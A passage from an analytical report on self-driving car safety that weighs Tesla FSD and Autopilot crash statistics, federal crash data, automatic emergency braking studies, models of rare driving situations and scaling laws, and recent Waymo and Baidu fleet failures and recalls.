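The same adjustment for road mix makes Tesla's latest result look better. If the 2025 rates for each type of road had stayed the same, a fleet with 42% city driving would have had 0.211 major collisions per million miles. The reported rate is 0.167, about 21% lower after roughly ten months. The drop from 2024 to 2025, using the 2025 road mix for both years, was 28%. The two drops are about the same per year, so Tesla's figures do not show a slowdown. This comparison is rough because the dashboard covers only Hardware 4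 cars, which the quarterly report does not separate out.

Federal crash records are less favourable, and suggest that the rate of airbag crashes per mile with Tesla's driver assistance is about flat. Motorhead counted 414 of these crashes in the city and 536 on highways in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026, up 186% and 160% on a year earlier. Together they rose about 2.7-fold, and FSD mileage grew by roughly as much. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) put mileage at 11 million miles a day in the second quarter of 2025 and 14.1 million in the third. Tesla's running total then went from 8.2 billion miles in about February 2026 to 16.7 billion in late October, which is more than 30 million a day.

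The federal crash counts also allow a comparison of city and highway driving that doesn't require total mileage. As the city share of miles rose from 36% to 42%, the ratio of city to highway miles rose 29%, but the ratio of city to highway crashes rose only 10%. The crash rate in city driving therefore fell about 15% relative to highway driving, which agrees with the dashboard.

Motorhead describes a "significant deterioration in miles per collision" and argues that it appears even in Tesla's own reports. The headline twelve-month average in those reports rose between mid-2026 and October, but it could have done so even if the latest quarter got worse. Tesla does not publish the quarters separately, and the federal counts include the older Autopilot as well as FSD, so neither source can confirm or rule out the deterioration.

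Tesla's comparison with manual driving is even less reliable as a measure of progress. Its latest report gives one major collision every 2.03 million miles for manually driven Teslas with modern safety aids, which makes FSD look three times safer. In February, the manual figure was about 2.2 million, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. If drivers increasingly use FSD for easy miles and drive the hard ones themselves, the manual record will get worse and FSD's advantage will grow even if the software doesn't improve.

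Musk and other executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human. A Reuters investigation found that this figure compared airbag crashes in Teslas with all American crashes, including minor ones, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. The tow-away benchmark that Tesla uses now is a closer match, but Tesla estimates the benchmark's separate city and highway averages by applying the ratio between city and highway collisions in its own manually driven cars.

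Deaths are even harder to track. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the federal data for July 2026, the most for any month, and four of them were fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further cases in November. The fleet's mileage has more than doubled in a year, so a record count is expected and does not show a worse rate. Tesla's own data may also omit the worst crashes, because its automatic reporting system receives nothing if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, according to a letter that Senator Markey's office published in June 2026.

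### What Tesla's evidence dashboard can support

Only one of the dashboard's eight studies compares collision rates over time.

| Study | What Tesla measured | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mileage | Roads on which people use FSD | 63% of FSD miles are on highways, against 46% of manual miles | Describes use, not safety |
| 2. Warning signs | Emergency braking, hard acceleration and swerving per mile | 73–84% fewer emergency-braking activations in North America | No control for traffic, weather or time of day |
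| 3. Lane changes | 513 million FSD lane changes in North America | 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes | Drivers can stop a bad lane change before it causes a crash |
| 4. Fatigue | 1.6 million FSD highway miles and 2.1 million manual ones | One-third as many signs of fatigue with FSD | Drivers choose when to switch it on |
| 5. Collisions | 1.9 billion FSD miles and 25 billion manual ones | 40–69% fewer major collisions on city roads, 45% fewer on highways | Same as study 2 |
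| 6. European test fleet | 793,000 miles with trained drivers in eight countries | No collision that Tesla attributes to FSD | Too few miles |
| 7. Fixed routes | Over 230,000 tests in six European cities | No safety-critical event, over 99% passed | Routes chosen in advance |
| 8. Speed | 708 cases of driving above the detected limit | In 98% of high-speed cases, no faster than the median traffic around it | Does not measure crashes |

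Study 5 is the strongest because it compares cars from one maker, with the same sensors and crash definition, and separates four types of road. Tesla warns that it cannot adjust for congestion, rain, darkness or traffic difficulty, any of which may influence when people switch the system on. The company describes the results as associations, not proof of cause.

The test fleet in study 6 had no collisions in 793,000 miles, which is weak evidence of a low collision rate. FSD in North America had about 0.80 major and minor collisions per million miles in 2025. At that rate, a fleet would average about 0.6 collisions over the same distance and would have none about half the time. By the rule of three, the test fleet's record is consistent with a rate as high as 3.8 per million miles, almost five times FSD's.

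Some of FSD's advantage on the hardest streets, the small local ones, may come from human supervisors who step in early. In study 2, Tesla's European test drivers, who are trained to intervene as little as possible, had 683 emergency braking activations per million FSD miles on these streets, slightly more than the 654 for people driving Teslas themselves. North American customers, who take over whenever they like, had 56 with FSD on such streets, against 344 for manual driving. The European FSD figure is based on 37 events in 54,000 miles, and Tesla points out that it mixes software versions. On the other types of European road, FSD had at least 70% fewer activations than manual drivers.

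### The 25-fold claim for version 15

Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026 and plans a wide release in December. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a new vision network is "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no baseline. Faisal (2026) cites an estimate in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that this improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 for the previous version.

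Even if that estimate is right, it does not show that the software can drive without supervision. One critical intervention every 50,000 miles is 20 per million miles, and human drivers have 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. Unsupervised software would match that rate only if no more than about one in six of the situations that drivers judged critical ended in a reportable crash. At one intervention every 2,000 miles, the limit would be about one in 150.

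In October 2024 Musk told Tesla investors to expect version 13 of FSD to go five or six times as far between interventions as version 12.5. Fortune (2025) reported that a volunteer tracker had recorded a rise in highway miles per critical intervention from 85 on the version 12.5 builds to 724 on version 13.2, about 8.5 times as many. Musk called this "what exponential improvement looks like". But Tesla's highway crash rate did not improve between those versions. Cars using FSD went about 9.3 million highway miles per major collision from July to October 2024, and 8.5 million in 2025.

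A 25-fold improvement in interventions could be real and still barely change Tesla's crash figures. Crashes of supervised cars fall roughly into two groups, those where the driver fails to catch a dangerous software error and those that neither the driver nor the software could prevent. If drivers already catch nearly all the errors, most remaining crashes are in the second group, and a large fall in errors has little effect on the total. If drivers watch less carefully as errors become rarer, they miss a larger share of them, which offsets part of the gain.

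The tracker's numbers depend on volunteers, who decide whether to log a drive, where to go and which takeovers count as critical. They are probably more enthusiastic than the average owner and know from experience where the software fails, so they may take over sooner than others or avoid those places. As drivers get used to how a version drives, their judgement of what is dangerous also changes, even though the software hasn't. Each new version starts with few logged miles, mostly from customers who get early access. If volunteers had driven 10,000 highway miles with version 13.2, 724 miles per intervention would mean only about 14 interventions, and chance alone could move that count by a quarter either way.

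Progress also becomes harder to measure as the system improves, because critical interventions become rarer. Volunteers would need to drive about 150,000 miles without a critical intervention to show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once every 50,000 miles. Version 15 also relaxes driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, so interventions could fall partly because drivers who look at the road less will notice fewer errors.

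Musk has also promised that successive versions of the software would be safer than human drivers, and in April 2026 the electric-vehicle news site Electrek scored those promises "0 for 3". Interventions also don't capture every kind of error. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged. For cars entering opposing lanes or crossing double yellow lines, the agency listed 18 complaints but only two crash reports. Several cars made the same mistake at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. That kind of fix is an improvement, but too small to show up in any of the rates above.

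### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, California was the only place with a long public record of takeovers, or disengagements. Waymo's filings with the DMV work out at about 5,100 miles per disengagement for 2016, 11,000 for 2018, 13,200 for 2019 and nearly 30,000 for 2020. The figure fell below 8,000 for 2021, when the company expanded its testing in San Francisco. Waymo drove more than three times as many test miles that year, many of them on harder streets, so the drop does not mean its software became almost four times worse.

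Disengagement rates were even less reliable for comparing companies. For 2018, Apple reported a disengagement about every mile and Waymo one about every 11,000 miles. Much of that gap arose because Apple counted nearly every takeover, while Waymo left out those it judged unnecessary for safety.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles for the year to 30 November 2025, the last full year of the old reporting system. It cautions that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies did not have to report simulation, testing in other states, or miles driven under a deployment permit, the licence for a public service. A company's best driving could therefore disappear from the figures once it moved from testing to serving passengers. Tesla's FSD was never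 included, because the rules applied only to Level 3 and above.

The replacement measures are more exact. The DMV's proposal defines a hard-braking event as a test car slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, so an emergency stop on a 25 mph street does not count. Companies must also report the miles they drive in testing and in service, so outsiders can calculate rates. The hard-braking measure covers only testing, so it will not show whether Waymo's passenger cars brake hard less often over time. There is also no usable trend yet, because the new series has no earlier data and the old one is not a reliable basis for comparison.

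### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It has the best evidence of any feature discussed here because researchers can compare millions of cars with AEB to similar cars without it.

The largest study, published in January 2025, covers 98 million vehicles and comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Tesla cites the 52% figure to justify treating emergency-braking activations as a sign of danger.

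AEB improved slightly between the two generations. Out of every 100 front-to-rear crashes that would have happened without AEB, 54 still happened in the older cars and 48 in the newer ones. That is an 11% cut over about six model years, or roughly 2% a year. Going from no AEB to the first generation cut crashes by far more, so the evidence shows that gains have slowed.

Track tests show more progress than the PARTS result. In 2024 AAA, the American motoring association, compared 2024 model-year cars with 2017 and 2018 ones. At speeds up to 35 mph, the newer cars avoided every collision with a stopped car, while the older ones avoided about half. At 55 mph, none of the newer cars stopped in time. The PARTS result is smaller partly because real crashes include wet roads, cars that cut in late, and speeds at which braking helps but can't prevent the impact.

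Automatic emergency braking has a weaker benefit for pedestrians, especially at night. PARTS found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. A 2022 IIHS study found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overall, but no difference in the dark on roads without street lighting. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In 2019, AAA found that pedestrian detection did not work at night in any of the cars it tested.

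AAA also tested braking in simulated rain in 2021 by spraying water over the windscreen. The cars hit a stationary target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Neither this test nor AAA's night test has been repeated on newer models, so the evidence shows that AEB is weak in rain and darkness, but not whether it is improving.

NHTSA tried to speed up progress with a 2024 rule, FMVSS 127, that requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. Most carmakers must comply by September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, sued to overturn the rule in January 2025, arguing that existing technology could not meet it at reasonable cost. Unlike the voluntary agreement under which carmakers first fitted AEB widely, the rule sets a standard for performance at night, when crash data show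 the least benefit from it.

### Partial automation and the attention problem

Tesla's older Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed mainly on highways, has a longer published record than FSD. According to InsideEVs, drivers using it went 3.35 million miles per crash in the third quarter of 2018 and a record 7.63 million in the first quarter of 2024, which means the crash rate fell by about 14% a year. The published figures show no measurable gain since then. A year after the record, the figure was 7.44 million, and Electrek's *Tesla's Autopilot safety data is getting worse* reported a third straight year-on-year decline in the third quarter of 2025. Comparisons over time are uncertain because Tesla stopped publishing the data for more than a year and changed earlier figures when it resumed (Electrek, 2025). Better drivers may also have moved to FSD.

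Partial automation itself may not prevent crashes. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, published studies of Nissan and BMW systems that found little evidence of any benefit beyond that of AEB and the other crash-avoidance features in the same cars. Some Nissans with the system crashed less, but the difference also appeared on slower roads where drivers seldom use the system, so something else about those cars or their owners probably caused it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows, a convenience rather than a safety feature.

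These insurance results conflict with Tesla's finding that FSD cars have 45% fewer major highway collisions than manually driven Teslas. Tesla counts only miles driven with the software on, and drivers choose when to use it. The insurance studies compare cars with and without the feature over all their driving, so using the system only on easy miles doesn't make it look safer. The Nissan and BMW systems are much less capable than FSD, which could also explain the different results. An insurance study would separate these two explanations if it compared heavy FSD users with other owners of the same model who drive similar distances.

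The usual explanation for the missing benefit is complacency. A system that handles most of the driving leaves the human to monitor it, and people are bad at dull monitoring jobs. The more rarely the system fails, the less practice the driver gets in noticing failures. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Together they covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. With experience, they learned the timing of the warnings and did just enough to silence them. In a companion IIHS study, drivers of a Volvo with a similar system ate, looked at their phones and did other things unrelated to driving more often when the system was on.

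Tesla's dashboard contains evidence that FSD doesn't make drivers less attentive. Drivers using FSD on highways had one-third as many signs of fatigue per mile as manual drivers, and only 2.5% of FSD lane changes followed an attention warning in the previous seven seconds. In Europe, 92% of Tesla's test drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before an FSD lane change to the right, compared with 81% when steering themselves. But the European test drivers were trained employees, and a warning system counts only the inattention it can detect. Version 15 makes the camera's attention checks work with hats and sunglasses, which should catch more inattentive drivers, but it loosens the checks in the faster profiles, which will let more inattentive drivers go undetected.

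## Why are rare situations so hard, and does each further gain cost more?

Each further gain takes more miles of driving than the last, because a fleet finds the common problems first. If its mileage keeps multiplying, the fleet can still improve by the same percentage every year. But the failures behind the recalls and the freeway ban of 2026 mostly involved situations that engineers already knew about, such as stopped school buses and closed lanes, and extra miles alone would not have solved them.

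### A model of the long tail

Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew an example of a rare situation: a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. No single situation like this matters much, but there are so many kinds that a car keeps meeting new ones. Together, these situations are called the "long tail".

Suppose we rank every kind of difficult situation by how often it occurs, and the k-th commonest occurs p = c/k^s times per mile. Here c is the rate of the commonest kind, and s, which must be above 1, sets how fast the rates fall down the list. Suppose also that one encounter is enough for engineers to fix a kind for good. After N miles, the chance that the fleet has never met kind k is e^(−pN), the formula behind the rule of three. The fleet therefore meets never-seen situations at the rate

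U(N) = Σ p × e^(−pN), summed over all kinds k.

Kinds that occur more than about once in N miles have mostly turned up already. These are the kinds ranked above K = (cN)^(1/s). What remains is roughly the sum of c/k^s over all k beyond K, which is c × K^(1−s)/(s − 1). Putting in the value of K gives

U(N) ∝ N^−(1−1/s).

For s = 2, the rate falls as one over the square root of the miles driven, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much driving. The table uses s = 2 and assumes that the most common kind of situation occurs once every 100 miles.

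| Miles driven | Kinds met so far | Miles between never-seen situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 180 | 11,000 |
| 100 million | 1,800 | 110,000 |
| 10 billion | 18,000 | 1.1 million |

A tenfold cut takes 32 times as many miles if s = 3, 1,000 times as many if s = 1.5, and a million times as many if s = 1.2.

If the fleet's total mileage grows by a factor of g every year, the rate of never-seen situations is divided by g^(1−1/s) every year, so it falls by the same percentage each time. With s = 2, doubling the total every year cuts the rate by 29% a year. Waymo's total grew from 127 to 271 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year, which would cut the rate by 40% a year.

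However, the growth has to continue, and Waymo has lately added a nearly constant 50 million miles a quarter. If it kept adding 200 million miles a year, the model's annual cut would shrink from 24% to 16% and then 12%. In May 2026, Waymo still planned to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to SFist (2026). In November it was providing just over half a million a week.

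Waymo has too little crash data to estimate s. Its injury crashes of the kinds a careful driver can usually prevent, measured relative to human drivers, were 38% lower after September 2025 than before. The model predicts a fall of 59% for s = 2 and 42% for s = 1.5, or somewhat smaller falls if it includes Waymo's earlier test miles. The 95% range for the actual change is from a 65% fall to an 8% rise, which includes both predictions.

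### Where the model fails

Engineers can rarely fix a situation after encountering it only once. If they need ten examples of each kind, the rate of unsolved situations is about 3.5 times higher at every mileage (for s = 2) than if one were enough. Cutting that rate tenfold still takes 100 times the miles. Incomplete fixes are a bigger problem, because the overall rate cannot fall below the rate of failures that remain after the fixes.

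Fixes can also cause new errors. A rule that keeps a car away from one hazard may steer it into another, and this contributed to Waymo's construction-zone incidents. If every update adds a few faults, safety stops improving once engineers add faults as fast as the fleet finds them.

Old miles also lose some of their value as cities rebuild junctions and companies expand to new cities and new kinds of road. If experience stays relevant for only five years, N is the mileage of the last five years, and the safety of a fleet of constant size levels off even with perfect engineers. Waymo carried its first freeway passengers in November 2025, and its long record on city streets had given it little experience with traffic cones at 65 mph.

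The model is too pessimistic because it treats every kind of rare situation as separate, although solving one may solve others like it. Olson thinks solving them together is the only way forward, and compares the alternative, collecting every edge case, to a game of Pokémon. He argues that a 16-year-old who has just passed a driving course has seen very little but can reason through a new situation. He has an interest in this argument, since May Mobility sells a system built on that idea. Still, solving related kinds together would change the slope of the model's curve, while better fixes for single cases would only lower the whole curve.

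### The curse of rarity

Rare situations are hard to encounter, and a neural network also has to learn from them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the problem is difficult because dangerous events are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, and that the exact shape of the tail is not essential. Henry Liu is the Michigan researcher who objected to Waymo's comparisons with human drivers.

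A network learns by small changes to its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of n examples, calculates the change Y that would improve the result for each one, and applies the average, (1/n) × ΣY. Suppose that only a small fraction ρ of the examples are safety-critical, and that the changes from all the others average out to zero. Those other changes still vary from example to example, so they add noise to the average but no information.

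Liu and Feng compare this average with one that sets every ordinary example to zero, which has the same expected value. If ordinary and critical examples produce changes of similar size, the variance of the full average is at least 1/ρ times larger, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, training needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision. With batches of 512, a critical example would appear in about one batch in 2,000.

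They describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. The variance is inversely proportional to frequency, so events that are ten times rarer bring ten times the variance. A safer car also produces fewer critical events to learn from, so the problem gets worse as the system improves.

The assumption of similar size is the weak point. Liu and Feng say it holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once a network handles normal driving well, ordinary examples should change the parameters only slightly, and the noise should shrink. The factor of a million is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

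Still, standard techniques for rebalancing data usually cope with ratios below 1,000, while the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical driving events often exceeds a million. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), adds that the training data need near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show what a successful escape looks like. That version put the safety of automated cars "significantly below that of human drivers". Waymo's record on city streets has since made this judgement out of date, so rarity makes progress harder without setting a low limit on it.

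### Remedies and their evidence

Most miles contain little of interest, so developers search their recordings for the useful parts. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a tool called Omnitag, which uses machine learning to search video, audio and lidar recordings. This saves labour and computing time, but the fleet still has to drive the miles to collect the recordings.

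*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a method for choosing training data. MOSAIC divides the data into domains, estimates how quickly more examples from each would raise the planner's scores, and keeps adding data from the domain with the largest expected gain. The resulting planner beat planners trained on other selections, with up to 80% less data. The scores measure compliance with driving rules in a benchmark, not crashes. This kind of gain also comes only once. In the long-tail model with s = 2, getting five times as much from every mile cuts the rate of unseen situations by 55%, but each later doubling of miles cuts the rate by the same percentage as before.

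*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises earlier work on a planner called ONE-Drive, in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

Liu and Feng's remedy, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains a network only on safety-critical moments. They report that this dramatically reduces the variance, as their theorem predicts. But they used the method for testing, with the network controlling the cars around the vehicle under test and learning dangerous manoeuvres that would expose its faults. The result supports faster testing, but gives less reason to expect that the method would make the tested car drive better. Deciding which moments are critical is also difficult, and the answer differs from task to task.

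Simulation can produce rare events on demand. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can prove a car always drives "correctly", because the rules have exceptions, such as running a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry. It proposes instead to estimate the probability that the time left before a collision would fall below a safety threshold in ordinary traffic. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Liu and Feng add that methods of this type become very inefficient in complicated scenes, which limits many of them to short episodes with few road users.

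Newer simulators generate camera images, so a planner can train on scenes that nobody drove. *SimScale* (2025) takes this approach partly because real data bring diminishing gains. It cites studies in which planners kept improving, but by smaller and smaller amounts, as the training set grew from thousands to millions of driving logs.

Olson's hope that better reasoning will replace rote experience is harder to assess. Waymo runs a benchmark of rare driving scenes that scores each planned path against paths that human raters have judged. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) compares published methods on this benchmark, and nine of the ten best score between 7.84 and 8.05. Scores this close together could mean that each further gain takes more effort, or that the benchmark does not distinguish between good planners.

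### Waymo's scaling laws

Waymo has measured how much a driving model improves with more data and computing power (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Their models receive a map, the state of the traffic lights and five seconds of recorded movement, and predict what up to eight road users will do over the next 11 seconds. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on seven budgets of computing power.

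For each computing budget C, the researchers found the model size and amount of data that gave the best predictions. The best size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so with ten times the computing power, the best model is 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving models need far more data for their size. The researchers suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, and a model needs a lot of driving data to cover the less common behaviour.

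They measured the error by how little probability the model gave to what road users actually did. It followed the curve

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞, with b below zero.

The formula with the constant L∞ fitted the results much better than the one without it. In that formula, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a smaller percentage as the error approaches L∞, instead of by the same percentage every time. Part of L∞ may be real uncertainty, since nobody can fully predict what a pedestrian will do next. But the team's leading explanations are the limited data, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of the scene that the models received. If these explanations are right, better data and inputs would lower L∞.

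The team also tested whether better forecasts gave better driving. They adapted the forecasting models to plan a path along a given route and ran them in 30-second simulated scenarios. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Better forecasts did give better driving in these simulations, and failures fell towards a constant as the training budget rose, as before. The curve can't be used to estimate a crash rate, because two of the three kinds of failure measure difference from human driving rather than danger, and the other road users were recordings or imitations. The team cautions that its budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law for the driving results.

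The models also learned to plan for the Waymo car from the movements of other road users alone. Ten miles of other road users' movements were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. This could reduce the driving needed to collect data, because a car in traffic records many others for every mile it drives.

Part of the slowdown may depend on the type of model. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (March 2026) compared two planners on simulated training sets that roughly doubled in size each time. The planner that outputs a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner, which builds its path by refining random noise, kept improving at the same pace up to the largest set. These sets are far smaller than Waymo's, so the diffusion planner could still slow down with more data.

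### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. This happens every day, and Tech Brew notes that many in the field don't consider it an edge case.

By November 2025, Austin's school district had listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. Waymo updated its software that November and filed a recall in December, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that Austin's district counted at least five more violations after Waymo had told it of a fix.

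In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The defect could make a car slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it. This suggests that the cars had often detected the bus but misjudged when it was safe to move off. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a witness or a camera, so violations could have occurred without one.

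People may also have caused some errors. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car stopped behind a bus, then moved off after a remote employee mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

### Two fleets that stopped in traffic

In December 2025, a fire cut the power in parts of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stalled at the junctions and blocked streets, and the company shut down its service. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

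Waymo's cars already had a procedure for dark traffic lights. The company explained afterwards that they treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut caused a surge of requests that created a backlog. For example, a team that can answer 100 requests a minute would keep up with 90, but at 120 its queue would grow by 20 every minute. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

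Baidu had a larger failure in Wuhan at about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, when its Apollo Go cars began to stop in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and counted more than 100 stopped cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited local media reports that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

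The most specific account of the cause comes from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Its *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the rule for reaching a minimal risk condition and made them stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Baidu has not confirmed this account. By September it had published neither the cause nor the fix, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

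Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. China began to authorise robotaxis again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and in August Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of the city. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost or unstable connection safely with its onboard system instead of relying on remote help. If the portal's account is right, that is the correct remedy. The car itself would then have to find a safe place to stop, which is the harder part of the problem.

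### Freeway construction zones

In April and May 2026, within six months of Waymo opening its freeway service to the public, 13 of its cars entered closed construction areas. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that six in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. One passenger said the car sped up through the site with police behind it. Parks' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo first stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, then suspended its whole freeway service on 19 May.

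The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Its notice gave two possible causes: the software could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo changed the software to deal better with construction and emergency closures. Freeway rides resumed from 29 July.

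Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo then limited the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closures. But Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three days later, on 9 November, three cars drove through coned-off roadworks.

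On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Officers had to block it with their own vehicles (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

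Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on the remedy. Waymo has given no date for resuming freeway rides, and its street service continues.

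There is little sign that the summer's fix worked. Waymo's cars entered closed areas 13 times in about five weeks in spring, and 11 times in 40 days in autumn. The daily rate was about a quarter lower in autumn, but counts this small are consistent with anything from a two-thirds fall to a two-thirds rise. Waymo's public crash data leave out freeways, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate per mile.

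The spring failures were rare relative to the number of construction zones Waymo's cars drove through. In May, Waymo said that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over five weeks, that is at least 350,000 passages, with about one failure in every 27,000, or a success rate of 99.996%. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data for edge cases, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned they need about 99.997%. Most of Waymo's passages were probably on city streets, though, so the failure rate on freeways must have been considerably higher.

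### Known situations and shared faults

Engineers had foreseen all of these situations. Waymo's software already had ways to handle school buses, dark traffic lights and construction zones, and Baidu's cars apparently had a rule for a lost connection. In the long-tail model, these are among the more common kinds of situation, and the fleets had met most of them many times. The failures are therefore evidence against the assumption that an encounter leads to a lasting fix, and weaker evidence that new kinds of situation never run out.

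Dividing situations more finely changes this picture somewhat, because common elements such as police officers, cross traffic and obstructions can combine in a rare sequence, as they did on 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and issued a separate recall for this fault on 19 November.

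If most failures are unusual combinations of this kind, "construction zone" covers thousands of different situations, and the tail is heavier than a list of categories suggests. The failures after a fix can help decide between the two explanations. If they have the same cause as the earlier ones, the fix was poor, whereas different causes mean the fleet is working through successively rarer situations. NHTSA's school-bus review is meant to identify the causes of the later incidents, so it could provide direct evidence.

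The other common feature is that one fault affects many cars. If each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, independently of the others, the fleet averages one stall a day, which a tow truck can deal with. If all 1,000 cars instead stall together on one day in every 1,000, the average is the same, but the fleet blocks a city's main roads about once every three years.

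Stopping is usually the safe choice for a single car that cannot continue, but it becomes dangerous when 100 cars do it at once on a ring road, or when dozens block the junctions that fire engines need. Shared software also has an advantage, because a good fix reaches every car within weeks, while human drivers have to learn the same lesson one at a time.

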